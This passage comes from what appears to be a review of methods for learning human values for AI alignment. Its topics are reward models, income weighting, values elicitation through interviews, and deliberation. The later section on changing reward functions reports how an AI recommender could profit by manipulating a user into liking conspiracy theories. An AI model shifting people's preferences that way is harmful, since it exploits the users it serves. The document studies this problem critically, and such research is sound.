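Standard learning ranks answers correctly by average benefit when hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every answer. Income doesn't do this in the grant example, because it matters far more for one answer than for the other. The Borda count also gives relatively little weight to extreme preferences. This hurts the low-income students, but the researchers note that favoring the people with the strongest preferences could be dangerous in other cases.

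### Predicting a range of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues' remedy, distributional preference learning, makes the reward model predict a range of scores for each answer instead of a single score. In one version, each answer has a mean and a variance, and

P(A over B) = Φ((mean of A − mean of B) / √(variance of A + variance of B))

where Φ converts the result into a probability using the normal distribution. If A's mean is 1 higher and both variances are 0.5, A wins 84% of the time. If both variances are 8, it wins only 60%. A wide range of scores for an answer suggests that its rating depends on something missing from the data.

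The researchers tested the method on a public dataset from Anthropic, in which raters had judged some pairs of answers by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. They combined the two sets without telling the reward model which criterion applied to each pair, then calculated the share of the variation in scores that the answers explained. This share was 0.89 for the helpfulness ratings alone, 0.77 for the harmlessness ratings alone and 0.53 for the combined set, so the method detected that information was missing.

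They also tested whether the method could help to resist jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a system into giving a harmful answer:

| Reward model trained on the combined ratings | Preferred the harmful answer | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and variance | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and variance, cautious | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical | 32.1% | 66.2% |
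| Categorical, cautious | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The categorical version gives a probability to each of several possible scores. The cautious versions use the 1st percentile of each answer's predicted range as its score. Predicting a range made the model easier to fool, except in the cautious versions.

It isn't clear that caution would help the low-income students. In the example above, the lowest score for the grant information is −1 and the lowest for other content is 0, so a cautious system would leave out the grant information. But we could equally treat missing the information as a loss of 20 for low-income students, rather than receiving it as a gain of 20, and the cautious system would then include it. Comparing the two answers reveals only the gap between their scores, so it gives no reason to prefer either description.

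Siththaranjan and colleagues did not test the method on differences in income. A developer could use it to detect that people disagree about the grant information, but she would have to work out without the method's help that income was the reason. The researchers recommend examining such answers individually before releasing a system.

### Separate reward models for different people

If people want different things, a developer can predict each person's preferences instead of averaging everyone's ratings. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that does this using a few of each person's own ratings. A neural network called the encoder summarises those ratings as a short list of numbers, which the reward model uses alongside the question and answer to predict the score that person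 would give. The developer needs to know which ratings came from the same person, but not anyone's income or age.

The researchers tested this with simulated users, which they created from a dataset in which GPT-4 had scored answers for qualities such as helpfulness and honesty. One type of user always chose the more helpful answer and another the more honest one. The researchers removed pairs of answers on which all the users agreed, because these were of little use for the test. Their method predicted choices far better than a standard reward model did. It still did better when they reversed a quarter of the sample ratings that it used to identify a user's preferences.

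The method did worse in a later, harder test. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found that the encoder can end up producing the same summary for everyone. Because the reward model can predict many choices from the text alone, it learns to ignore the summary. The system then works like a single reward model, which neglects minorities.

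Their fix uses an imaginary opposite for each user. They swap the preferred and rejected answers in all her ratings and train the encoder to produce a mirror-image summary for the swapped set. An encoder that gave everyone the same summary would fail this requirement. The table shows how often each method predicted users' choices correctly:

| Test | Standard | Distributional | Variational | Swap-guided |
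|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two types of user (Poddar and colleagues) | 49.8% | 49.6% | 74.8% | – |
| Four types of user (Poddar and colleagues) | 53.5% | 52.9% | 61.5% | – |
| Two types of user (Kim and Kim) | 62.6% | 62.7% | 62.7% | 63.7% |
| Four types of user (Kim and Kim) | 57.4% | 57.7% | 57.1% | 62.2% |

The two papers used different language models. The standard model also did better than guessing in Kim and Kim's test with two types, which suggests that their users agreed more often. If so, a personal model could add less.

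With four types, the variational method collapsed at every setting Kim and Kim tried. Their own swap-guided method gained about 5 points but was still wrong about 38% of the time. With two types, the variational method's summaries did vary between users at the setting shown here, but it was no more accurate than the standard method. A developer therefore can't assume that a method is personalising usefully just because its summaries differ between users.

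Simulated users like these follow one fixed principle, which real people rarely do. Poddar and colleagues say a key limitation is the lack of large, realistic datasets from diverse users. In PRISM-X, which used a different method, real people only marginally preferred a personalised model.

A personal model can also learn a person's constraints along with her tastes. For example, it might learn that someone likes cheap toothache remedies and keep recommending them after she gets a pay rise, until she gives it new ratings. Even new ratings might not help if her preferences had adapted to poverty, and a model fitted only to her would not learn from people who expect more.

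### Protecting the worst-served group

Personal models don't help when everyone has to share one system. For that case, Chakraborty and colleagues proposed a method based on the egalitarian rule that a society should make its worst-off members as well off as possible.

The method starts with several reward models. An algorithm assigns each rater to the reward model that best predicts their choices, refits each model to its assigned raters, and repeats. In experiments where GPT-4 simulated the raters, the algorithm had sorted every rater into the correct group after four rounds. During reinforcement learning, the method repeatedly checks which group's reward model gives the language model's answers the lowest score, and trains the language model to raise that score.

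In a small experiment on film reviews, 80% of simulated raters wanted positive reviews and 20% wanted short ones. Standard training produced positive but long reviews, while the new method produced ones that were positive and short.

The larger experiments used three pairs of groups. GPT-4 judged how often each trained model's answers suited a group better than those of the model before training. Averaged over the three pairs, the results were:

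| Training | Wins for group 1 | Wins for group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| One reward model, 10:1 pool | 55.0% | 45.4% |
| One reward model, 6:1 pool | 55.0% | 48.0% |
| One reward model, 2:1 pool | 56.3% | 48.2% |
| One reward model, 1:1 pool | 55.2% | 52.9% |
| Protecting the worst-served group | 56.6% | 57.2% |

With a 10:1 pool, training made the model worse for the smaller group than no training. Balancing the pool achieved nearly two thirds of the new method's improvement and used only one reward model. Neither approach made the larger group worse off. Each test used only 50 prompts, so the difference between the two approaches could be partly due to chance.

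The method also takes a lot of compute. *MPO* (2025), which proposes an alternative that needs less, reports that the method requires training several reward models and that balancing competing objectives can make training unstable.

Deciding which group is worst served is a more basic difficulty. Only the gaps between a reward model's scores are meaningful, so researchers can't tell from the ratings alone whether a score of 2 for one group is better or worse than a score of 3 for another. They can put the scores on a common scale, for example by setting each group's average to zero, but this assumes that the groups' averages represent equal satisfaction.

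The groups the algorithm finds might not correspond to income either. It could separate people who like long answers from people who like short ones, leaving rich and poor people mixed in both groups.

### Distributional weights

Economists have a more direct correction for purchases, where income affects what people can offer. They multiply each person's willingness to pay by a distributional weight, which is larger for people with lower incomes. A common formula is

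weight = (average income / person's income)^η

where η sets how quickly an extra pound becomes less important as income rises. At η = 0 every pound counts the same, and at η = 1 a pound counts half as much for someone with twice the income.

An earlier example compared a woman on 20,000 who would pay at most 1,903 for an item with a woman on 100,000 who would pay 4,877, although the poorer woman wanted it twice as much. The table weights their offers, with the richer woman's income as the reference point:

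| η | Weight on the poorer woman's money | Her weighted offer | The richer woman's offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1,903 | 4,877 |
| 0.5 | 2.24 | 4,255 | 4,877 |
| 1 | 5.00 | 9,515 | 4,877 |

At η = 1, the poorer woman's weighted offer is about twice the richer woman's. This matches how much they want the item because the original example assumed that money loses importance at that rate. At η = 0.5, the richer woman still gets the item.

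An analyst who doesn't know people's incomes might give more weight to anyone who offers to pay little. Augias and colleagues show how a regulator could use such weights to divide a market. They note that the approach makes sense when differences in willingness to pay mainly reflect what people can afford. Otherwise it could give extra weight to a millionaire who offers £5 for an opera ticket because he dislikes opera.

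### Inferring the weights from policy

Someone still has to choose η. One option is to infer the weights that would explain how governments treat people with different incomes. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2022), in *(Machine) Learning What Policies Value*, did this for PROGRESA, a large anti-poverty programme in Mexico.

Officials may put a household first in a programme because it would benefit most or because they care more about it. To separate these reasons, the researchers used data from a randomised trial to estimate how much each kind of household gained in consumption, health and schooling. They then found the weights on households and outcomes that best explained the programme's ranking.

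The ranking was consistent with valuing a gain to an indigenous household 11.7% less than the same gain to another household, even though indigenous households were more likely to receive the programme. They benefited so much more than others that an official who valued everyone equally would have ranked them even higher. The implied value of a gain also fell by 0.14% for each 1% of extra household income, so a gain to a household with twice the income counted about 9% less.

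The method assumes that officials value only the outcomes in the analysis and that the ranking reflects accurate knowledge of who would benefit. If officials underestimated how much the programme would help indigenous households, their mistake would look like a low value placed on those households' welfare. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that observing choices is not enough to separate such mistakes from values, and the same problem applies to a government's choices.

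Björkegren and colleagues present the inferred values as a way to audit a policy and help design better ones. In a 2021 survey, they found that Mexican residents gave broadly similar weights when asked about hypothetical allocations. This agreement is somewhat reassuring, but a developer in another country would still need a reason to adopt the same weights.

### Asking the public for the weights

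Researchers can also ask people about their values directly. Layard and Oparina (2026), in *What is the public's social welfare function?*, asked 2,068 British adults how important it was to help people with different levels of life satisfaction.

Respondents used a scale from 0 to 10 for life satisfaction. The researchers set the importance of raising someone from 2 to 3 at 100 and asked for the importance of each higher step. The median answer was 83 for raising someone from 3 to 4, and 49 for raising someone from 9 to 10. To summarise the answers, they assumed that the importance of a one-point gain is proportional to

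(current life satisfaction)^(−α)

where α measures aversion to inequality. At α = 0, everyone's gains count equally, and the larger α is, the more priority goes to people who are worse off. Their estimate was 0.48, at which a gain for someone at 9 counts 59% as much as a gain for someone at 3.

This priority is distinct from η. A pound may matter more to a poor person because she has fewer pounds, even if nobody gives her happiness extra priority. Layard and Oparina tried to measure that priority separately by asking about life satisfaction.

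The answers varied with the respondents' own household income. The last column of the table shows how many people at 9 would have to gain a point to match a one-point gain for 1,000 people at 3:

| Household income | α | People at 9 needed to match 1,000 at 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Below £20,000 | 0.44 | 1,622 |
| £20,000 to £39,999 | 0.46 | 1,658 |
| £40,000 to £59,999 | 0.49 | 1,713 |
| £60,000 or more | 0.54 | 1,810 |

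A programme that helped 1,700 people at 9 would therefore rank above one that helped 1,000 people at 3 under the poorest respondents' weights, but below it under the richest respondents' weights. So if a developer used such weights to correct for income, the weights themselves would depend on which income group supplied them.

The differences are modest, and the evidence for them isn't strong (p = 0.034). Education could explain part of the pattern, since people with more education found the questions clearer, and those who found them clearer usually gave more egalitarian answers. The 21% of respondents who said the questions made no sense at all had an estimated α of −0.10, compared with 0.61 for those who said they made complete sense. Many in the first group gave every step the same importance, more likely out of confusion than from a belief in equal treatment.

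The results also don't show that richer people are more egalitarian about money. Layard and Oparina cite earlier studies in which richer people were less averse to income inequality than poorer people. A rich person may lose money when a government redistributes income, but the survey did not ask anyone to give up life satisfaction.

How researchers ask the question can affect estimates of aversion to income inequality far more than the respondent's income does. In earlier studies, the estimates were usually between 0.1 and 0.5 when researchers asked about taking money from someone rich to help someone poorer, but ranged from 1 to over 3 when they asked people to choose between whole societies with different incomes. Many people may have no settled degree of aversion and form one in response to the question.

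### The data and judgements each correction needs

The corrections differ in what a developer would have to record and what she would have to decide:

| Correction | Data beyond ordinary ratings or purchases | Moral judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Reweighting raters | Each rater's income and the incomes of the target population | Whom the system should represent |
| Predicting a range of scores | None | How far to avoid answers that some people dislike |
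| Personal reward models | Several ratings from each person | Whether to serve wants that low income may have shaped |
| Protecting the worst-served group | Several ratings from each person | How to compare groups, and how much priority the worst-served should get |
| Distributional weights | Each buyer's income | How much more a gain to a poorer person should count |

Reweighting by income and applying distributional weights both require income data, which ordinary rating records don't contain. A developer could collect it fairly easily by asking each new rater to choose an income band, though some would decline. In the British survey, 23% of respondents have no recorded household income.

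More data would not settle the moral judgements. A survey can measure how much priority the public would give to the badly off, but someone has to decide whether to follow the public, and whether to use the average view or that of the people most affected. Leaving the data uncorrected doesn't avoid the decision. *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning* (Rosenfeld and Xu, 2026) points out that giving everyone equal weight is also a judgement about how to distribute benefits.

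Even with the right data and agreed weights, a developer would not know why a low-income rater preferred the home remedy for toothache. If the rater distrusts dentists, the system should probably respect that, but if she can't afford one, it might do better to tell her where to get free treatment.

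## Trials of methods that ask about context and reasons

A developer could ask a rater why she prefers home remedies for toothache. Most existing methods learned what people value from their behaviour, so Chen, Tielman and Heylen (2023), in *AI Alignment Dialogues*, suggested that users and AI systems should reach alignment by talking, and explored the idea with focus groups. Other researchers have since used language models to interview hundreds of people about what they want and why.

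### Moral graph elicitation

*What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) introduced moral graph elicitation, one of the most elaborate of these methods. Following the philosopher Charles Taylor, the paper defines a value as a criterion that people use in choosing and that is not merely a means to something else. For example, someone picking a restaurant for a reunion with an old friend may check that it is open and that it suits an intimate conversation. Only the second criterion counts as a value, because it reflects something the person cares about for its own sake.

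The method starts with a chat in which GPT-4 asks a participant how ChatGPT should answer a difficult question. In the trial, participants could choose a question from a Christian girl considering an abortion, a parent whose ten-year-old refuses to do his homework, or someone asking what weapons the 6 January rioters used. If a participant replies with a slogan or a rule, the chatbot asks what good the rule protects. It may also ask about a similar choice in the participant's own life and what they paid attention to when they made it.

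GPT-4 then turns her answers into a values card with a title, a short summary and a list of things to attend to. A card called "Igniting Curiosity", for instance, lists signs of real interest and chances to guide people towards their passions. She can ask for changes until she is satisfied. If GPT-4 finds that an earlier participant's card expresses the same value, she sees that card instead.

Finally, each participant reads three short stories by GPT-4 in which a person moves from one value to another, and says whether that person became wiser. The new value is wiser in a given context if someone who has learned to choose by it no longer needs the old one, because the new value covers what mattered about the old one or balances it with other concerns. Participants thought that a parent who moved from instilling discipline to igniting curiosity had become wiser about motivating a child, since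 both values are about a sense of achievement. They saw no such relation between igniting curiosity and fostering a healthy family environment, which serve different goods.

Each such majority judgement becomes a link in a graph. To find the wisest values, the researchers used PageRank, an algorithm for ranking web pages that gives a link more weight if it comes from a highly ranked page. Suppose 30 people judge curiosity wiser than discipline, and 10 others judge that finding out why the boy avoids his homework is wiser than curiosity. Counting votes puts curiosity first, by 30 to 10. In a simple version of PageRank, each value gets 1 point, plus 85% of the points of any value that people judged less wise than it. Discipline then has 1 point and curiosity has 1 + 0.85 = 1.85, so finding out why ranks first with 1 + 0.85 × 1.85 = 2.57.

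The ranking can therefore reveal an insight that few people had. But it also lets 10 people decide the result, on the assumption that the 30 who moved from discipline to curiosity would agree with the next step too.

### The trial with 500 Americans

Klingefjord and colleagues recruited 500 people through Prolific, matched to the US population by age, sex and political affiliation. Half finished within 15 minutes, and 97% ended up with a values card. The resulting graph had 85 values and 100 links.

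In a follow-up survey, 89.1% of participants felt well represented, 70.3% said they had learned something about other people's values, and 75.2% said they had gained respect for the other participants. People whose first answers sounded like political slogans felt just as well represented as the rest. Two comparison groups of 300 used Pol.is, a website where people write short statements and vote on each other's, and gave lower scores on all the survey questions the researchers considered relevant.

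These results help show whether the public would accept such a process, but they are weak evidence that the cards are accurate. People often recognise themselves in vague and flattering descriptions, such as those in horoscopes. In the trial, participants saw a mixture of cards written for their chosen question and cards written for the other two, and picked those they thought wise to apply. They picked 38.2% of the first group and 38.3% of the second. Klingefjord and colleagues take this as a sign that the values carry over to new situations, but we would also expect it if the cards were too general to belong to any question. The system had also chosen cards that resembled each participant's own, which would reduce any difference. In a stricter test, participants would see their own card and a stranger's card on the same question, and say which one came from their interview.

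The researchers also showed each participant her value next to one that others had judged wiser and one they had judged less wise, and 89% of participants thought their value's position was fair. Elsewhere the researchers describe this as people endorsing the wiser value ahead of their own. That is a stronger claim, because someone can think the ranking is fair and still prefer her own value.

Some evidence suggests that the ranking gives more weight to relevant experience. In 60 of the conversations about abortion, the participant said she had had an abortion or considered one. The value these women expressed most often, "Informed Autonomy", came up in 22% of those conversations. As more people took part, it rose to the top of the PageRank order but slipped slightly in a count of direct votes. People with direct experience of an issue are often too few to win a vote on it, and reweighting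 raters can't solve that problem. The method would help with it if this result held more widely, but the evidence covers only one value on one question.

Klingefjord and colleagues had not yet trained a model on the graph, so the trial could not show how such a model would behave. They illustrate how the cards guide a system mainly with a single conversation between GPT-4 and one of the researchers.

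### How the interviewer can steer the answers

One published conversation from the trial shows how much the interviewer can affect the result. A woman said that ChatGPT should tell the girl not to have an abortion, because it would be murder. After asking about her life and faith, GPT-4 produced a card called "Religious Adherence", about helping users follow their religious beliefs. She objected that she could not encourage Muslims or Buddhists to follow what she considered false religions. GPT-4 told her that the card was only about how ChatGPT should treat her, and she accepted it on the condition that it applied to fellow Christians. But the study was meant to combine the cards into guidance for a shared system, and the card in the transcript doesn't mention her condition.

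Her view of abortion is also missing from the card. Klingefjord and colleagues see this as progress, because the method moves from an ideological statement to the value underlying it. She might object that it removed what she cared about most.

The stories about becoming wiser could steer people more strongly, because GPT-4 writes each one to make the change look like a gain. Researchers could test this by giving some participants the same story in reverse, with a parent who gives up on curiosity and discovers discipline. If most people approved of both changes, their answers would reflect the storytelling more than the values. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that more work is needed to learn how far a convincing story can sway people.

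### Interviews that predict later judgements

Some trials check whether a model that has read someone's interview can predict her later answers, which is a stricter measure than satisfaction. Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, did this with 388 people, most of them recruited through Prolific. Each person had five minutes to convey her preferences about which articles to recommend, when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread, or what counts as a valid email address. Some answered GPT-4's questions, while others wrote a paragraph on their own or labelled examples. Everyone then judged new cases, and GPT-4 tried to predict each person's judgements from her earlier responses.

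Interviews led to better predictions than the written paragraphs in 6 of 10 comparisons, and people generally found the interviews no more demanding. Yes-or-no questions beat the paragraphs on all three topics, though the study was too small to rule out chance in the result on the ethics of stealing bread.

To check whether the interviews steered people's views, the researchers compared how people judged the new cases after an interview and after writing a paragraph. They found no sign of a shift, but each method had only 20 to 30 participants per topic. If 25 people split evenly on a case, the margin of error on their share of "yes" answers is about 20 percentage points, so the study could have missed a moderate shift. A five-minute interview about email addresses also has little chance of changing anyone's outlook.

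In *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, Blair, Larson and Law (2025) tested interviews designed to encourage people to think again. They asked 21 people at the University of Waterloo in Canada to judge whether a character in a simple game was behaving respectfully as it picked apples and collected rubbish around other characters' orchards. Participants first explained their reactions to a few examples. A language model then guessed which features of the behaviour mattered to them, suggested others they might consider, and asked for a response. It also asked about the example it was least sure how to classify. A second study used the same method with nine people and dilemmas in which a self-driving car must harm one group or another.

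Afterwards, participants labelled 50 scenarios, and the researchers measured how well different methods predicted the labels:

| Method | Respectful behaviour | Self-driving car |
|---|---|---|
| Language model, with reflective dialogue | 68% | 65% |
| Language model, with examples and explanations only | 59% | 53% |
| Small neural network trained on 30 of the person's own labels | 59% | 79% |
| Small neural network trained on everyone's labels | 48% | 77% |

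The dialogue improved predictions by 9 points in the first study (95% confidence interval 5 to 13) and by 12 in the second (4 to 27). People disagreed widely about respect, and a network trained on everyone's labels did no better than guessing there. They agreed more about the car, where the networks did better than the dialogue but needed more labels. *Democratizing Reward Design for Personal and Representative Value-Alignment* (2024) appears to be an earlier report of the same studies, so it is not independent support.

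Part of the gain may come from the dialogue changing what people thought. In interviews afterwards, five of the 21 participants in the first study said the model's suggestions prompted them to reconsider what respect meant. Everyone labelled the scenarios after the dialogue, so a model that had suggested a new criterion to people could predict that they would use it, while the simpler method had no record of the suggestion. The dialogue method would then seem better at inferring people's existing values than it was. Persuasion probably doesn't explain the whole gain, because the people judging the car dilemmas mostly kept their original criteria and the dialogue still seemed to help. To separate the two effects, researchers could ask people to label some scenarios before the dialogue as well as after it.

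Blair and colleagues see such changes as a benefit, because people often construct their preferences as they answer an unfamiliar question. On that view, no settled definition of respect existed for the dialogue to distort. But the final definition would still depend partly on which suggestions the model happened to make.

These interviews all took place before anyone used the resulting system. *Co-Constructing Alignment* (2026) argues that users should also be able to negotiate a system's values while they use it, and describes research on this as still limited.

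### Group deliberation

Researchers can let people respond to each other instead of interviewing them separately. In Collective Constitutional AI, a 2023 project by Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, about 1,000 Americans used Pol.is to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot. The researchers trained a model on the rules with the broadest support and compared it with one trained on rules written by Anthropic. The two did about equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and the model trained on the public's rules showed less social bias. Unlike the moral graph trial, this project tested a trained model, but the tests did not measure how well the model reflected the participants' values.

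Klingefjord and colleagues object that rules chosen in this way are too vague to guide a system. One popular statement was that the AI should be fun, and another was that it should always do the right thing. The vagueness comes partly from the method, because a statement is more likely to win support from every side if each side can read it differently.

*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes the "Habermas machine", a system that drafts statements of common ground. Participants wrote their opinions on a social or political question, a language model drafted a group statement, participants criticised it, and the model revised it. Across experiments with 5,734 people, participants preferred the model's statements to those of human mediators, and groups' views often moved closer together. Participants may have learned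 from each other's arguments, or a fluent summary may have drawn them towards its own wording, and their agreement alone doesn't show which happened.

A larger sample doesn't guarantee that the people with most at stake will be heard. For *STELA* (2024), Bergman, Marchal and colleagues asked members of four historically under-represented groups in the United States to discuss how a language model should behave. This approach fits Coyne's evidence model of rating, in which raters contribute knowledge that the designers lack. The results are mainly qualitative, so they show which concerns these groups raised but not how common the concerns are.

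### Thick models of value

The researchers who developed moral graph elicitation later joined a larger group to write *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025), which argues that AI systems need richer representations of values, called "thick models of value". The paper contrasts these with preference rankings, which leave out reasons, and with plain text such as "be helpful", which leaves a system to guess what the words require. For example, if a student asks for the answers to a take-home exam, a system told to be helpful might supply the answers, refuse, or explain the ideas behind them.

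A thick model limits what can count as a value or a norm (a shared rule of behaviour). Like values cards, it might require a value to be part of living well and not just a means to something else. It might accept a norm only if a community follows it, or a new value only if people can explain why it improves on an old one. Edelman and colleagues say such limits would help systems separate lasting values from addictions, fads and slogans, represent goods that people share, and apply values in new situations.

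There is little evidence for these benefits so far. Their comparison of the three approaches describes thick models as "still mostly theoretical", with few implementations, and their main worked example is the 2024 moral graph trial. They also leave open whether values collected this way can reliably guide a system's behaviour in ways that users would endorse. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) adds that the proposal describes what good alignment would look like but provides no mechanism for training a system to achieve it.

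Researchers could test values cards fairly directly by giving one model a group's cards and another model the same people's views as plain text, then asking those people which model handles unfamiliar situations better.

### Whether reasons correct for income

According to de Font-Reaulx, a system needs people's reasons in order to predict their choices when their income changes. Interviews could supply those reasons. Suppose the woman with toothache says she prefers a home remedy because it is cheap. In moral graph elicitation, the chatbot would treat cheapness as a means and ask what she is saving for. Her card might record that she wants a secure home for her children. However, a system that had only her card might send her to a dentist she can't afford, so it would also need her budget.

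Adaptive preferences are harder to correct in this way. One of the Calcutta widows who had come to regard poor health as normal might sincerely say that trying not to burden her family is part of living well. Her answer meets the definition of a value, so the method would record it. Reflection might change her mind if she learned something new, such as that treatment was available and would cost her family nothing. The participants who redefined respect did so after seeing examples and suggestions they had not considered. But they were students and others at one university thinking about a game, so their experience is weak evidence of whether a conversation can undo years of low expectations.

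Researchers could test whether interviews separate what people value from what they can afford by interviewing people before and after a lasting rise in income. If the values people described stayed the same while their purchases changed, the interviews would be separating the two. If the values changed as well, the earlier answers might have been adaptive preferences, or the people might have learned something new. None of the interview trials followed people whose income changed.

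The people who take part may also differ in income from those who don't. Klingefjord and colleagues did not match their 500 Americans to the population by income. Their interviews took only 15 minutes, and paying people makes it easier for them to spare the time. Longer forms of reflection would exclude more people with two jobs or young children unless the researchers also covered childcare and lost wages. The cost for developers is moderate. The 500 interviews add up to 125 hours of participants' time, but they covered only three questions.

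Even an accurate account of someone's reasons may not predict what she does. Klingefjord and colleagues argue that people can describe in detail what they attend to only if they have often chosen that way, which would make values hard to fake. That is plausible, but the trial did not compare the cards with anyone's behaviour. In Li, Tamkin and colleagues' study, one participant wrote that email addresses should end in ".com" or "co.uk" and later accepted one ending in ".edu". The prediction studies also tested judgements about imaginary cases, not conduct. Someone who condemns stealing bread for a hungry child might do it if her own child were hungry.

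If people's stated reasons don't match what they do, the mismatch wouldn't show which of the two a system should follow. If a woman says she values time with her children but works every weekend, she may be mistaken about her priorities or need the money. A researcher could ask whether she would work fewer weekends for the same pay, but her answer would be another stated preference unless someone could offer her the choice.

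### Whether reasons correct for period and society

These methods do less to address the objection that inferred values are specific to one period and kind of society. Klingefjord and colleagues studied Americans and say it is unknown how well their process would work in countries with very different cultures, such as Nigeria, China and the United Arab Emirates. The other interview studies recruited English-speaking Prolific users and people at North American universities. None of these trials included people outside market economies.

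The questions may also carry cultural assumptions. When someone cites a rule, the moral graph chatbot looks for a personal good behind it. But a person who obeys a religious law because it is God's law may think that is the final reason. Treating her rule as a sign of some further value is a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense. Moral graph elicitation might therefore understate disagreement between societies, because it translates everyone's reasons into the same form.

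### When an AI system can change what people want

Values can also change after the interview, and the system itself may change them. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) show in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* that this makes it hard to say what a system should aim for. They extend the usual mathematics of reinforcement learning to let a person's reward function change over time and in response to the system's actions.

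In an example from Carroll and colleagues, Bob dislikes conspiracy theories but would come to love them if a recommender system showed him enough. His first exposure scores −100 by his original preferences and turns him into a conspiracy theorist. Each later exposure scores +100 by his new ones. If leaving him alone scores 0 and the system adds up how Bob feels at each moment, three rounds of conspiracy theories score −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, so the best policy is to convert him. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning to maximise clicks have an objective much like this one.

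A system could instead judge everything by the preferences Bob had at the start. That protects him if he starts out disliking conspiracy theories. But if he already believes them, the system will keep supplying them, even though he would lose his taste for them if it stopped. The researchers call this "reward lock-in". Similarly, judging everything by a poor user's initial preferences would preserve any low expectations she started with.

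The same influence can seem good if the story changes but the numbers don't. Suppose a widow dislikes talking about her health, so the first conversation about treatment scores −100, but she comes to value such conversations and each later one scores +100. Most people would want an assistant to start that conversation, although the calculation is identical to Bob's. A formula that uses only the scores can't distinguish manipulation from help in overcoming an adaptive preference.

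Carroll and colleagues compared eight possible targets and found problems with all of them. Some reward the system for influencing people in ways they would not want, and others are so cautious that they would often have the system do nothing. One cautious rule allows only policies that are at least as good as inaction according to every reward function the person might come to have. It would rule out showing Bob conspiracy theories, but it would also stop the assistant from talking to the widow. The researchers remain cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help friends whose preferences are changing, even without a theory of how to do it.

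### Learning from historical change

Another approach is to learn how values have changed in the past. In *ProgressGym*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained 18 language models on texts from nine centuries, so that each model reflected the writing of its period. They used the models to set three tasks for alignment methods: keeping up with changing values, predicting the next changes, and handling people and AI systems influencing each other's values. They aimed to stop AI systems from locking in the moral mistakes of the present.

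Of the methods in this section, this one most directly addresses the charge of historical specificity, because it treats present values as one stage in a longer history. But for most of those nine centuries few people could write, and fewer still had their writing preserved. A model of a medieval century therefore mostly reflects its clergy, lawyers and scholars, and could miss what labourers valued. Predicting a trend also doesn't show that the trend is progress. Someone in 1900 who extrapolated the growth of nationalism might have made an accurate forecast that would have been a terrible moral guide. A developer would still need a normative assumption about which changes to follow.

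### Governing how AI shapes preferences

Kanwal and Tran think that AI systems can't avoid influencing preferences, and that designers should therefore set limits on the influence. They describe preferences as having four layers, which are immediate wants, practical goals, commitments tied to a person's identity, and abstract values. In their model, the system tries to improve a person's wellbeing over time, but only in ways that satisfy certain constraints. One constraint, inner coherence, limits the total conflict between her layers:

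D₀ + γD₁ + γ²D₂ + … ≤ ε

Here D measures how strongly the layers disagree at each step, γ reduces the weight of later conflict, and ε is the most conflict the designers will allow. Another constraint, reflective endorsement, requires that she not much regret what happened, judged by the preferences she has at the end.

The proposal is a sketch, and Kanwal and Tran support it with research on how preferences form, not with a trial. Both constraints also have difficulty with adaptive preferences. The fox who decides the grapes are sour has resolved his inner conflict and has no regrets, so he satisfies both. In Kanwal and Tran's example, someone works long hours to support her family and finds the work harms her family life. They suggest she may need to revise her goal of earning more. This is reasonable advice for a well-paid lawyer, but a cleaner who can barely pay her rent may have no better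 option than to keep working. A system could reduce her conflict by helping her find better-paid work, or by encouraging her to expect less from family life.

Bob would also pass the test of reflective endorsement after his conversion, because he would be glad it had happened. Kanwal and Tran therefore want separate limits on manipulation and on distorting people's beliefs. Designers would have to decide where to set each limit and find a way to measure preferences and beliefs that nobody can observe directly. An interview could supply some of that information, but Kanwal and Tran count asking people about their preferences as one of the things that shape those preferences.
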